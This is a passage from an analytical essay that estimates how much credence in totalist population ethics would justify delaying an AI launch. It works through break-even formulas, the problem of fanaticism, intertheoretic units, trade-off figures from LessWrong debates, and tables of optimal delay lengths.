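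The last two rows describe someone who thinks a delay achieves almost nothing, since even the sceptical guess that a year removes 1% of the risk amounts to 0.2 points here. With a K of 1,000, that person needs a credence in totalism of 6% or 61%, depending on the row, before waiting makes sense. With a K of one million, a credence below 0.1% is enough in every row.

A value over 100% means that neither view favours waiting. For example, if K is 10 and the delay removes 0.01 points, the formula gives 664%. Even someone certain of totalism would launch now, because ten times 0.01 is 0.1 points, much less than the 0.61 points that the deaths during the year are worth.

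If c* is below zero and the delay reduces the risk, both views favour waiting. This happens when δ is above about 0.61 points, the threshold for people alive today. If the delay raises the risk, δ and c* are both negative, but both views favour launching now.

The two views therefore disagree only when δ is between about 0.61/K and 0.61 points. Outside this range, a person's credence in totalism makes no difference. If K is 10, the range runs from 0.06 to 0.61 points. If K is 1,000, it starts at 0.0006 points and covers almost any small reduction anyone is likely to propose.

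Someone who already knows their credence can turn the formula round and ask how much risk a year must remove:

δ > d(1 − p) / [1 + c(K − 1)].

For someone with a 10% credence in totalism and a K of 1,000, the denominator is about 101, so the threshold falls from 0.61 to 0.006 points. They should treat extinction as about 100 times as bad as the loss to people alive today.

People who are unsure about δ or K should average those inputs before calculating c*, rather than average the resulting values of c*. Someone who sees a 10% chance that a year's research removes 0.1 points, and otherwise expects it to remove nothing, should set δ to 0.01 points. If δ and K are correlated, they should average the product (K − 1)δ instead. For instance, if research works best in the cases where humanity would soon die out for other reasons, later generations would gain less from a delay than the separate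 averages suggest.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that a year of life is worth the same on both views, and the same whether it goes to someone alive today or to someone who would otherwise never exist. Many people doubt the second assumption. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky argues both sides. His utilitarian side imagines a 1% chance of a future with 10^18 people. Cutting extinction risk by one part in 100 million would then help 100 million people in expectation, compared with perhaps 10,000 whom a very successful donor could save from an early death today. His other side grants that extra happy lives are better than nothing, but suspects that they matter less after some point, or that no number of them can outweigh helping people who already exist.

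If a year in an extra life counts for a hundredth of a year in an existing one, K − 1 falls to a hundredth of its value and c* rises a hundredfold. If each extra life matters less than the one before, another assumption of the derivation fails, namely that value is linear. For example, if all later generations together could never be worth more than nine times the future of people alive today, K could never exceed 10, however long humanity lasted. If extra lives can't outweigh existing ones at all, K is 1 and the decision follows the person-affecting view.

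The formula is also linear in probability, so it values a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the future at exactly a thousandth of the future's value. Someone who is averse to risking human extinction would give extinction more weight and so need a lower credence in totalism to favor delay.

Third, the formula assumes that a totalist loses nothing important if the long future starts a year later. This is a safe assumption if the future lasts 800 million years, but not if it is short. If humanity would die out on a fixed date 10,000 years from now, losing a year would be about as bad for a totalist as adding 0.008 points of launch risk, which would offset most of the benefit of a 0.01-point reduction.

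Background risk matters more. If it is 0.1% a year and a safe launch would end it, a totalist would wait only for a reduction of more than 0.08 points, so the last two rows of the table would have no break-even credence at any K. In the row for 0.1 points, c* at a K of 1,000 would rise from 0.5% to about 3%. The table is therefore reliable for very small reductions only if background risk is much lower than 0.1% a year or AI would do little to remove it.

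### Why large populations favour totalism

For a fixed reduction in risk, c* approaches zero as K grows. Greaves and Ord prove a more general result in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). They consider an action that makes the present generation slightly better off but adds a small chance of extinction, much as an early launch does. As the possible future population grows, the expected loss on totalism (their "Total View") grows without limit. On the rival views they consider, the advantage of the risky action never exceeds some fixed amount. So for any credence in totalism above zero, a large enough population gives the safe action the higher expected value across the views. Greaves and Ord say that totalism then "overpowers" the other views.

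Besides person-affecting views, totalism's rivals include a view that values the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, and views on which each additional person adds less value than the one before. To avoid being outweighed by totalism, a rival view would have to prefer the risky action more and more strongly as more future people came under threat. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory does this.

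Their example with realistic numbers shows how little credence in totalism may be necessary. In it, humanity lasts another million years, with seven billion new people each century, each living 100 years. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. There are 10,000 later generations, so the lower risk is worth a tenth of a generation's well-being, while the sacrifice takes away a thousandth. The net gain under totalism is therefore 99 times the loss under the person-affecting view, and a credence of 1% in totalism is enough to justify the sacrifice.

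The formula for c* gives nearly the same answer. If the sacrifice of 0.001 replaces d(1 − p), δ is 0.00001, and K − 1 is 10,000, then c* is 99/10,000. The answers differ slightly because extinction in the example only prevents later generations from existing, while a failed AI launch would also kill everyone alive.

They get a much larger ratio for settling space. If people today accepted a 10% lower quality of life for a century to start settlements on 100,000 planets, the gain under totalism could be 100 million times the loss under the person-affecting view. This assumes that each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio would still be about 50.

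Greaves and Ord add a qualification about *critical-level* views, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its quality is above some positive level. The stakes on these views grow with population just as they do on totalism, so totalism can't overpower them, and the two combine instead. A person with 40% credence in totalism and 10% in a critical-level view should act as if they had 50% credence in a view whose critical level is a fifth as high. If future lives were excellent, combining the views would lower K only slightly. If they were barely above the combined level, K − 1 would be close to zero, and if they were below it, a large future would count against waiting.

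### Should a small credence decide?

Many readers will respond to this result by distrusting the averaging rather than by concluding that AI should be delayed. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when an improbable view dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person is in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, under which entering the left room has a value of −1 and entering the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a duty-based theory, under which the values are −10,000 for the left and −1,000 for the right. The credence-weighted averages are about −101 for the left and −12 for the right, so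 the robot enters the right room, even though it is almost certain of the theory that favours the left.

Szabo and colleagues prove that, on their definition, no rule is more fanatical than maximising expected choiceworthiness. They propose replacing the average with a median or a *trimmed mean*, which leaves out the most extreme evaluations. If there are only two views, the median is the evaluation given by the view with more than half the credence, so the break-even credence is one half for any K. If a trimmed mean left out 5% of the credence at each end, totalism would have no influence below a credence of 5%. With a K of 1,000 and a reduction of 0.1 points, c* would rise from 0.5% to about 5.5%.

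Their objection is partly democratic. They treat a theory's credence as how much a society supports it, and doubt that people would trust a machine that ignored the majority's views. If c were the share of citizens who accept totalism, then at a c* of 0.5%, one citizen in 200 could decide when everyone else gets AI medicine. That seems much harder to defend than one person giving some weight to their own doubts.

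But ignoring the stakes also has drawbacks. Under the median rule, someone with 51% credence in the person-affecting view would launch early for a tiny gain to people alive today, despite having 49% credence in totalism, on which the loss would be hundreds of times larger. Acting on the theory one finds most likely has the further problem that the answer can depend on how one divides up the theories. Suppose a person gives 40% credence to totalism, 30% to a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, and 30% to one that also counts children born during the delay. Totalism is the most likely of the three, but if the person treated the two person-affecting views as one theory, that theory would be more likely, at 60%.

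MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend expected choiceworthiness by pointing out that fanaticism also arises from uncertainty about facts. Someone who is sure of their values but not of the facts should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and this possibility could dominate all their other decisions. MacAskill and colleagues admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, but they expect the best one for factual uncertainty to be the best for moral uncertainty too.

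Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the solutions will carry over. One popular solution caps how good an outcome can be. A cap may be reasonable for a person's own preferences, but totalism has none, because it holds that another happy life adds the same value however many there already are. One could adopt a different theory with a cap, but any credence left in ordinary totalism would cause the same problem. Totalism also gives infinite value to a future with infinitely many happy people. Even a tiny chance of such a future makes K infinite and c* zero, so using the formula with a finite K means ignoring that chance.

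Greaves and Ord accept that some cases of overpowering discredit the rule that produces them. A minuscule credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire should not guide anyone's behaviour, and nobody should hand over their wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical rewards through secret powers (Pascal's Mugging). Greaves and Ord think that reducing extinction risk is more like insuring a home, which is sensible even when the chance of a claim is well under 1%, because totalism has many serious defenders and an honest inquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence. Following totalism in this case isn't repugnant either, since most people already think extinction would be very bad.

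By that standard, the objection is weak for much of the table. With a K of 1,000 and a reduction of 0.1 points or more, c* is at most 0.5%, so someone with a 1% credence in totalism should wait, and 1% is not an absurdly small credence. The objection is stronger when K depends on there being ten billion people around every star. With a K of 10^19 and a reduction of 0.1 points, c* is about 5 × 10^−19, so a person would have to delay even if they were practically certain that totalism was false.

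The comparison with insurance is inexact, though, because the credence in totalism and the chance of preventing extinction are both small. In Greaves and Ord's example, the chance that totalism is true *and* that the sacrifice prevents extinction is 1% of one in 100,000, or one in ten million. In the one-year example, with the same 1% credence, it is one in 20,000. Someone who ignores all chances below one in a million could accept the argument in the one-year example and reject Greaves and Ord's.

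### The choice of unit

To compare values across two moral theories, we have to choose a common unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people at a well-being level of 50 with 16 people at a level of 25. The larger population has 200 more units of total well-being, while the smaller has an average that is 25 units higher. With equal credence in totalism and the average view, the larger population has the higher expected value if one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being. But neither theory implies that these units are equal. If we multiply all of the average view's values by a million, the smaller population has the higher expected value.

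The formula for c* measures both views in a unit they share, the value of a longer life for someone who already exists. Greaves and Ord call this approach *content-based*. The choice of unit can change the result. A unit that makes everything on the person-affecting view s times as important relative to totalism multiplies the break-even odds, c*/(1 − c*), by s. With K = 1,000 and a reduction of 0.1 points, setting s to 100 raises c* from 0.5% to about 34%. When both views favor the same option, changing the unit makes no difference.

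*Structural* approaches try to give each theory an equal say by matching the spread of its values. One could set the gap between extinction and a perfectly safe launch to be the same on both views, although totalism would otherwise make it K times as large. When K is large, the break-even credence then becomes

c* ≈ 1 − δ / [d(1 − p)].

K no longer appears in the formula, so the break-even credence in totalism is the same whether the future holds a trillion people or 10^23. It is about 18% for a reduction of 0.5 points and about 84% for a reduction of 0.1 points. If we make only the gap between waiting a year and launching now equal across the two views, c* is one half whenever they conflict. Greaves and Ord conclude that overpowering is considerably harder on structural approaches, though still possible on some.

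Baker thinks avoiding fanaticism this way isn't worth it, because it makes the rule insensitive to how much is at stake. If a person who is half convinced of totalism learns that the future could be a million times larger, they should surely have more reason to protect it, but this version of the formula gives them no more reason than before. A defender of structural units could reply that a theory shouldn't gain influence merely because it implies that more things matter. But this reply is stronger against theories that simply multiply the importance of everything by a million than against totalism, which values each person's year of life exactly as the person-affecting view does and only counts more people.

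A person who can't decide on a unit might split their credence between several. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this for a man who is almost sure that utilitarianism is true but gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying. One unit makes a lie infinitely worse than letting ten people die, and another makes the ban trivial compared with saving lives. Even a small credence in the second unit then lets him lie to save the ten people.

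Splitting credence between units does not give a clear answer for AI. Suppose a person gives equal credence to the life-year unit and to the structural unit that matches the gap between extinction and a safe launch, and that K is 1,000 and δ is 0.1 points. If they keep the person-affecting view's values fixed and shrink totalism's in the second unit, c* is about 1%. If they keep totalism's values fixed and enlarge the person-affecting view's, c* is about 72%. In both cases, the larger values dominate the average. The person has to decide which view's importance is uncertain, and it is hard to see what would settle that.

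In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces both the problem of units and the dominance of high-stakes theories to how people assign values to options under each theory. He proposes asking how much a person would desire an option, supposing the theory were true. Supposing totalism, a person might want to prevent extinction 100 times as much as they want to prevent the loss to people alive today, rather than 70,000 times. Their K would then be 100, and they would need a credence in totalism of about 5% to wait a year for a 0.1-point reduction in risk. Someone whose desire to prevent extinction was relatively stronger on the same supposition would need a lower credence, even if the two agreed on every fact about AI.

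## What published trade-off figures imply

People who argue about delaying AI rarely state their credence in totalism, but a few have said how much risk a year's delay would have to remove for them to support it. We can use the formula for c* in reverse to find the credence that would justify that figure, given a value of K.

Most of these figures come from a discussion of Katja Grace's post *Winning the power to lose* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Grace argues that people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down are mostly on the same side, because everyone would benefit from a great future and nobody would benefit from being dead. She thinks they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that if AI destroys humanity, the side that got its way will be no better off than the other. Commenters replied that people also disagree about values, and some of them gave numbers.

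### How much risk for a year?

In the comments on Grace's post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, all things considered, he would accept a year of delay to reduce existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If deaths were the only harm from delay, he would accept it for a reduction of 0.002 points. The forum user habryka doubted that any government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse a risk closer to 0.01%. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards acceleration, thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

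Greenblatt puts yearly deaths at about 0.7% of the population. Dividing 0.7% by each figure gives the weight on extinction. A weight of 1 means extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and a weight of 350 means it is 350 times as bad. In the formula for c*, this weight is 1 + c(K − 1), so we can solve for c.

| Figure | Reduction needed per year of delay | Weight on extinction | Credence in totalism if K is 1,000 | If K is 70,000 |
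|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost | 0.002 points | 350 | 35% | 0.5% |
| habryka, for society | 0.01 points | 70 | 7% | 0.1% |
| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1 points | 7 | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| Barnett, for common sense | Nearer 1 point | 0.7 | None | None |

The division leaves out the factor 1 − p. At a launch risk of 20%, all four weights would be a fifth lower.

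Barnett's figure gives a weight below 1. Taken literally, that weight implies that extinction is less bad than the deaths of the people it kills, which no credence in totalism can produce. But he said only that common sense is *closer* to 1%, and 0.7% would fit that description. He expects AI to make people's lives much better as well as longer. A delay would deprive the survivors of a year of that improvement, which could push the figure above the death share.

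The weight of 350 is small for someone who takes totalism seriously. If K is 70,000, the modest estimate in which nobody leaves Earth, it implies a credence in totalism of only 0.5%. Greenblatt describes himself as "mostly longtermist", meaning he cares mainly about the long-run future. Someone with even a 50% credence in totalism and the same K should wait a year for a fall of 0.00002 points, a hundredth of his figure.

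Greenblatt says in a footnote that his figure gives some weight to common-sense ethics. He may have been compromising between two answers. If the person-affecting view requires 0.7 points and totalism with a K of 70,000 requires 0.00001, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is just under 0.003 points. He doesn't say he did this, but it would be a natural way to pick a number, and it gives totalism much less influence than averaging values would. The figure could also be a plain expected-value result if he expected a shorter future, though he doesn't explain it that way. At a credence of 50%, a weight of 350 requires a K of about 700, which is roughly what follows from a one-in-400 chance of the long, safe future and a dangerous one otherwise.

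Large sacrifices make these weights easier to judge. One critic of effective altruism suspects that many in the movement would let 90% of humanity die of old age to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. He thinks this puts the human species far above actual human lives. That trade implies a weight of 90, about a quarter of Greenblatt's 350. At a weight of 350, letting 90% of people die would be worth it to lower the risk by about 0.26 points. Many people who find 0.002 points a year reasonable would probably hesitate over that trade, although both use the same weight.

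The spread between the figures matters for policies under discussion in 2026, such as Amodei's proposed legal waiting period, which would cause an estimated delay of three and a half to five months. To be worthwhile, the waiting period would have to lower the risk by 0.0006 to 0.0008 points at 0.002 points a year, or by 0.3 to 0.4 points at 1 point a year.

### Why the 0.1% is not a moral weight

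Greenblatt's two figures differ by a factor of 50 because the larger one includes the risk of outside shocks during a delay. He assumes the United States is already taking strong action against AI risk, so a nuclear war or a pandemic might leave worse people in charge of AI. He puts the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year and thinks it would have a substantial chance of greatly increasing the risk from AI.

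If the average shock raised the launch risk by 10 points, research would have to remove 0.1 points a year to keep the risk constant. Almost all of the 0.1 would then be an estimate of how unstable the world is, and only about 0.002 would depend on the value of future people. The weight of 7 in the table is therefore much too low as a measure of what Greenblatt cares about. habryka had read the 0.1% as a straightforward trade of extinction risk for a year of AI's benefits, and accepted it when Greenblatt explained this.

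Someone certain of totalism could arrive at the same figure. With the inputs in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (10% progress a year and a background risk of 0.1%), a totalist launches when the risk is about 0.9% and another year of research would remove about 0.1 points. So someone who would accept 0.1 points a year might think either that future people matter only a little, or that they matter more than anything else and the world is dangerous without AI.

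### Low figures without totalism

Greenblatt also thinks 0.1% is about right for common-sense views, for reasons that have little to do with distant generations. He thinks most people don't find it terrible when someone dies after a reasonably long and healthy life, and care much more about whether their children will grow up and live normally. He starts from the death rate for Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halves it to allow for people's greater concern for children, which gives roughly 0.1%.

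He reaches a similar answer another way. He guesses that people would say preventing the deaths of children and younger adults matters five to ten times as much as letting old people live to 130. If most of the deaths during a delay count for a fifth to a tenth as much as deaths in a failed launch, the 0.7% falls to between 0.07% and 0.14%. Logan Riggs, another commenter, writes that someone who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a year's delay for a fall of 0.1 points, or possibly even 0.02, because young children rarely die. In the table, 0.02 points corresponds to a weight of 35, but a parent could arrive at that figure while giving no weight to people who do not yet exist.

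Barnett infers from how people spend money that they care mainly about those already alive. Societies spend far more on health care and medical research than on preventing extinction. He takes government borrowing and falling birth rates as further signs. Greenblatt replies that by this standard people hardly care about ageing either, since they spend even less on fighting it. Barnett answers that much ordinary medicine and anti-smoking campaigns slow the damage of ageing, although they aren't called anti-ageing measures, and that people would pay high prices for a treatment that worked. Greenblatt partly accepts this.

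Such spending is weak evidence either way, because people have never had the option of accepting a small chance of extinction in exchange for a year of faster medical progress.

People may also object more to causing deaths than to failing to prevent them. In the same discussion, David Patterson imagines injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200. Her life expectancy would rise a lot, but almost any parent would still be furious. Someone who feels the same about AI would want to delay it even if the delay reduced risk by less than a count of deaths would require.

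The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Greenblatt suspects that people would react differently to speeding AI up by a year if this added 0.1 points of risk than to turning down a year's delay that would remove 0.1 points, though the formula treats these choices as identical. Because habryka asked what risk governments would accept to speed AI up, his 0.01% may partly reflect a preference for the status quo.

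Greenblatt guesses that if waiting could never reduce the risk from AI, a common-sense view that counts only existing people would favor indefinite delay once expected deaths reached somewhere between 5% and 20% of the population. If the average person has 40 years left and AI would add G more, the highest acceptable risk in expected-value terms is G/(40 + G). A limit of 5% implies a G of about 2 years, and a limit of 20% implies 10, both far below the 1,360 years in Bostrom's main case. People with such limits must either expect little from AI or strongly dislike gambling with everyone's lives, and neither attitude requires any credence in totalism.

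### The 1% rule

Riggs reasons that about 1% of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of doom by at least 1 percentage point. MichaelDickens pointed out that this holds only if people not yet born don't count, and Riggs agreed. Riggs also said he would accept a two-year delay to lower the risk from 1% to about zero, a reduction of only about half a percentage point per year of delay.

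Even for people alive today, the 1% rule requires too large a reduction in risk to justify delay, especially when the launch risk is high. If the risk were 80% and a year of research removed a hundredth of it, or 0.8 percentage points, someone following the rule would launch at once. The correct threshold is 0.15 points, so they should wait.

Critics also object that someone who followed the rule consistently would accept a 1% chance of extinction for every year by which AI came sooner. Over a century of such choices, the chance of extinction would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

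Defenders reply that people would take this gamble only once, because a successful launch would bring the longer lives they want and few other technologies offer long life at a similar risk of extinction. This seems right about a single launch. If ageing ended and the yearly death rate fell to 0.07%, the same reasoning would allow only about a 0.07% risk of extinction for each further year gained by moving faster. Taking that risk every year for a century would give a 7% chance of extinction, rather than 63%.

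The objection is stronger if AI arrives through a series of launches. Suppose six generations of models each carried a 1% risk and each brought medicine forward by a year. Someone who judged each launch separately would accept a total risk of almost 6%, and might never ask whether six years of faster progress were worth that risk.

The rule also doesn't limit how dangerous the single launch may be. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, someone following the rule launches at a 10% risk, because another year of research would remove only 1 percentage point. If research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, they launch at a 50% risk. Critics find this alarming, but it follows from caring only about people alive today, not from repeating the gamble.

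Some of the numbers in this dispute overstate the case for speed. One commenter used a life table from ChatGPT in which 49% of people alive today die within 30 years. On that table, people alive today would be better off with an immediate launch than with a perfectly safe one in 30 years, as long as the launch risk was below 49%. UN projections put the share who die at about 27%, so the launch risk would have to be below about 27%.

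One participant in the debate thinks a delay of about ten years before anyone builds vastly superhuman AI would probably make sense even under the 1% rule, especially if people could use weaker, well-controlled systems to reduce deaths in the meantime. He gives only about a 7% chance that society will come near the effort and delay that the rule would justify. If he is right, people who disagree about the moral weight of future generations can agree on most of what to do now.

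### A pause that costs 200 million lives

The LessWrong post *Guys I might be an e/acc* gives a complete calculation of whether its author's own estimates supported a pause. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The author did the calculation after reading, and mostly agreeing with, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

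The published figures are based on the assumptions that AI able to cure ageing will arrive in 40 years, that 60 million people will die each year until then, that the population will stay at 8 billion, and that a ten-year pause would halve a 10% risk of extinction.

| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before AI arrives | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Risk of extinction | 10% | 5% |
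| Expected deaths from extinction | 0.8 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The post's arithmetic is correct, apart from a misprint in the formula for one line, and gives a net loss of 200 million lives from the pause. The correct net loss among people alive at the start is slightly lower, at 170 million. Of the 600 million people who die during the pause, a tenth would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the pause deprives 540 million of a safe launch. The lower risk saves 5% of the other 7.4 billion, or 370 million. The post's figure is 30 million higher because it includes newborns who replace the people who die during the pause and are then killed by a failed launch.

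Commenters objected that guesses this rough can't support a conclusion. One noted that 200 million is only about 6% of the total. The 40-year timeline, which another singled out, doesn't affect the result, because the first 2.4 billion deaths happen with or without a pause. Small changes to the other inputs can reverse the result. A pause of just under seven years with the same effect on risk would leave people better off, and so would a ten-year pause that halved a risk of 15%. One commenter put the risk at 60%, and halving that would save a net 2 billion lives.

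The assumption that AI ends death matters as much. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the pause would deprive 270 million people of a longer life and still save 370 million from extinction. Another commenter suggested counting years of healthy life instead of deaths, which favors the pause if AI would add less than about 115 years to the average life, partly because people get ten more years before a launch that might kill them. The author imagines lifespans of 10,000 years, so counting years instead of deaths would not change their answer.

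The post counts whoever is alive when AI arrives. If only people alive today counted, the pause would look worse, because they would all be over 40 by then. If their death rate kept rising as in the earlier estimates, about 16% of the survivors would die during the ten-year pause, instead of 7.5%.

The author then considers how much humanity's survival matters apart from the people who would die. They imagine that humanity will die out in 200 years, peacefully and without suffering, and would spend 10 units of effort to lower the chance of this by one percentage point. They would spend 1,000 units to lower the chance of 200 million deaths by the same amount. They therefore value the whole future of humanity as much as 2 million lives, a hundredth of 200 million.

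For the pause to break even, the future would have to be worth far more. The pause lowers the chance of extinction by 5 points and costs 170 million lives, so later generations would have to be worth 170 million divided by 0.05, or 3.4 billion lives. That is about 0.4 times the value of everyone alive, and the break-even credence is

c* ≈ 0.4 / (K − 1).

If K is 1,000, c* is about 0.04%. With a 1% credence in totalism, the author's estimates would favour the pause as long as K was above about 43. The author's effort units measure how strongly the author wants something, and a person can feel little desire to create future people while suspecting that it might still be important. Treating the units as a measure of credence would imply a credence in totalism of about one in four million, which seems too low for anyone who admits to being unsure about ethics.

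One commenter imagined a trillion people living after AI arrives, and a pause that lowers extinction risk by only 0.1 percentage points. He pointed out that the pause would then save a billion of them in expectation. That is more than the 540 million people who would miss a safe launch, so someone certain of totalism should want the pause. But the break-even credence in totalism for a ten-year pause is about 54%, because the reduction in risk is so small and a trillion people is only 125 times the present population.

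## How the best length of delay changes with the credence

A break-even credence settles a choice between two fixed options, such as launching now and pausing for ten years. A government that can pause for as long as it likes has to find the best length, which depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

### Adding later generations to the timing model

Bostrom's formula gives E(t), the number of years the average person alive today can expect to live if the launch comes after t years. To include later generations, we can add a second term:

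1,400 w e^(−bt) (1 − p0 e^(−rt)).

As before, p0 is the launch risk today, r is the continuous rate of safety progress, and b is the background risk. The factor e^(−bt) is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the bracketed term is the chance that the launch then succeeds. The weight on later generations, w, is c(K − 1), or about cK when K is large. If w is 1, the existence of all later generations counts for as much as the 1,400 years that a successful launch gives each person alive today.

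The best date is the one at which a little more waiting would cost people alive today exactly as much as it gains for later generations. Writing p for the launch risk at that date, the condition is

e^(−m0 t) [(m0 − m1) − (m0 + r)p] = w e^(−bt) [(b + r)p − b],

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch.

The table shows how the best length of delay changes with the credence, assuming a 20% launch risk, safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1%. The second column uses Bostrom's constant death rate, and the third uses a more realistic rate that rises with age.

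| Weight on later generations (w) | Best wait at 2.5% a year | Best wait if the death rate rises with age | Credence in totalism if K is 1,000 | If K is 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 years | 9 years | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 years | 10 years | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 5 years | 13 years | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10 years | 17 years | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 8 | 20 years | 23 years | 0.8% | 0.01% |
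| 100 | 28 years | 28 years | 10% | 0.14% |
| Only later generations count | 29 years | 29 years | – | – |

Most of the change in the best delay happens when w is between 0.1 and 10. Below 0.1, later generations make little difference. Above 10, the deaths during the wait hardly count, and the background risk becomes the main reason to launch. At Bostrom's death rate, each doubling of w from 1 to 8 adds four or five years to the best delay.

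With a K of 70,000, the best wait is already 28 years at a credence in totalism of 0.15%, one year short of the longest wait that any credence could justify. People with very different moral views can therefore want almost the same delay. For example, Greenblatt's and habryka's trade-off figures implied weights on extinction of 350 and 70, which give best waits of about 29 and 28 years.

When K is small, the best length of delay depends on the credence over the credence's whole range. With a K of 10 and Bostrom's death rate, someone with a 10% credence in totalism should wait about six years, and someone certain of it should wait about 20. Even someone certain of totalism would not wait 29 years, because people alive today make up a tenth of everything a totalist cares about.

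The weight can come from the concerns of living people rather than from totalism, since many of them, including Häggström, care about future generations. If everyone alive cared as much about humanity's survival as about reaching the post-AI era, w would be 1 and the best wait would be about 14 years at realistic death rates, even if future people had no claims of their own.

### What a compromise would cost

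The best dates on the two views are 20 years apart, but a date between them is nearly as good on each view as that view's best date. The next table uses the death rate that rises with age.

| Launch after | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity reaches a good future |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 1,194 years | 87.8% |
| 9 years | 1,210 years | 91.4% |
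| 14 years | 1,196 years | 94.1% |
| 20 years | 1,150 years | 95.6% |
| 29 years | 1,049 years | 96.2% |

Waiting 14 years instead of nine lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by about 1%. It also gives later generations almost nine tenths of the improvement that a 29-year wait would bring. Extending the wait from 14 years to 29 takes another 147 years off the life expectancy of people alive today and raises the chance of a good future by only two percentage points.

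Someone who averages the views and accepts a K of 70,000 should still take those two points, because they apply to such a large future. But there are other ways to combine moral views. In reply to critics, Bostrom says the person-affecting view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Delegates bargain, and each side gives way where it loses least. Such a parliament might well settle on a delay of about 14 years, and a tenfold change in K would not necessarily change that.

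The table also gives break-even credences for pauses of fixed length. With a 20-year pause, people alive today each get 59 fewer years than with a nine-year pause, but the chance of a good future is 4.2 percentage points higher. The two pauses are equally good when 0.042 × 1,400 × w equals 59, so w is about 1. If K is 1,000, that is a credence in totalism of 0.1%. If the only alternative to a 29-year pause is launching now, a w of 0.31 is enough to justify the pause. A 20-year pause is better than launching now on both views.

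### Which inputs matter most

Below, one input changes at a time, and the others keep the values used so far, including the death rate that rises with age.

| Change | Only people alive today count | w = 1 | Only later generations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 14 years | 29 years |
| Constant death rate of 2.5% | 0.7 years | 7 years | 29 years |
| 60 years of life after launch, not 1,400 | 17 years | 28 years | 29 years |
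| Launch risk of 5% today | No wait | 3 years | 16 years |
| Launch risk of 50% today | 16 years | 22 years | 38 years |
| Safety progress of 1% a year | No wait | No wait | 79 years |
| Safety progress of 50% a year | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Background risk of 0.01% a year | 9 years | 15 years | 51 years |
| Background risk of 1% a year | 9 years | 9 years | 8 years |

For someone who cares only about later generations, the speed of safety progress has the largest effect on the best length of delay, which differs by 72 years between the slow and fast cases. Background risk comes next, at 43 years, followed by the starting launch risk, at 22. How soon people alive today die and how long they live after a launch make no difference.

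If only people alive today count, launch risk matters most, changing the best delay by 16 years across its range. The death rate, the length of life after launch and safety progress each change it by about eight or nine years. With w = 1, launch risk again matters most, at 19 years, followed by safety progress and the length of life after launch, at about 14 years each. These rankings depend partly on the range used for each input, which is hundredfold for background risk but only tenfold for launch risk.

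Changing the moral weight shifts the best delay by 20 years in the first row, but the size of this shift depends on how fast safety research progresses. If researchers remove half the remaining risk each year, the best delay is four years under one view and seven under the other. If they remove 1% a year, the best choice under one view is to launch at once, and under the other it is to wait until most people alive today have died. Two people who disagree about a pause might therefore resolve more of their disagreement by comparing their expectations of safety research than by comparing their views on population ethics.

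In the row for 60 years of life, people alive today have less reason to hurry. They also make up a smaller part of the future, so K rises from 1,000 to about 23,000, and the same 0.1% credence in totalism gives a weight of 23 instead of 1.

### What counts as background risk

The longest delays depend heavily on background risk, which nobody can measure well. McAleese distinguishes *state risks*, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from *step risks*, which come all at once when someone develops a dangerous technology. Using Ord's estimates, he puts state risks, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, at about 0.003% a year, and step risks other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, at about 8% over the century.

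McAleese thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk, but a totalist would stop waiting much sooner because safety research would have little left to fix. If state risks were the only background risk, the best wait for later generations would be about 62 years. Spreading the 8% evenly over the century raises the total background risk to about 0.08% a year and shortens the best wait to 31 years.

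Step risks would arrive unevenly, though. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 15 years, by which time the launch risk will have fallen from 20% to about 4%. If the technology has more than about a 4% chance of destroying humanity, a totalist should launch AI just before the technology arrives. If the chance is lower, a totalist should wait until the danger has passed and launch when AI is safer.

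McAleese would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies as well, which would lower the background risk and allow a longer delay to AI. But some of the same biology research probably also produces new medicines, so people alive today might be harmed by slower medical progress as well as by the delay to AI.

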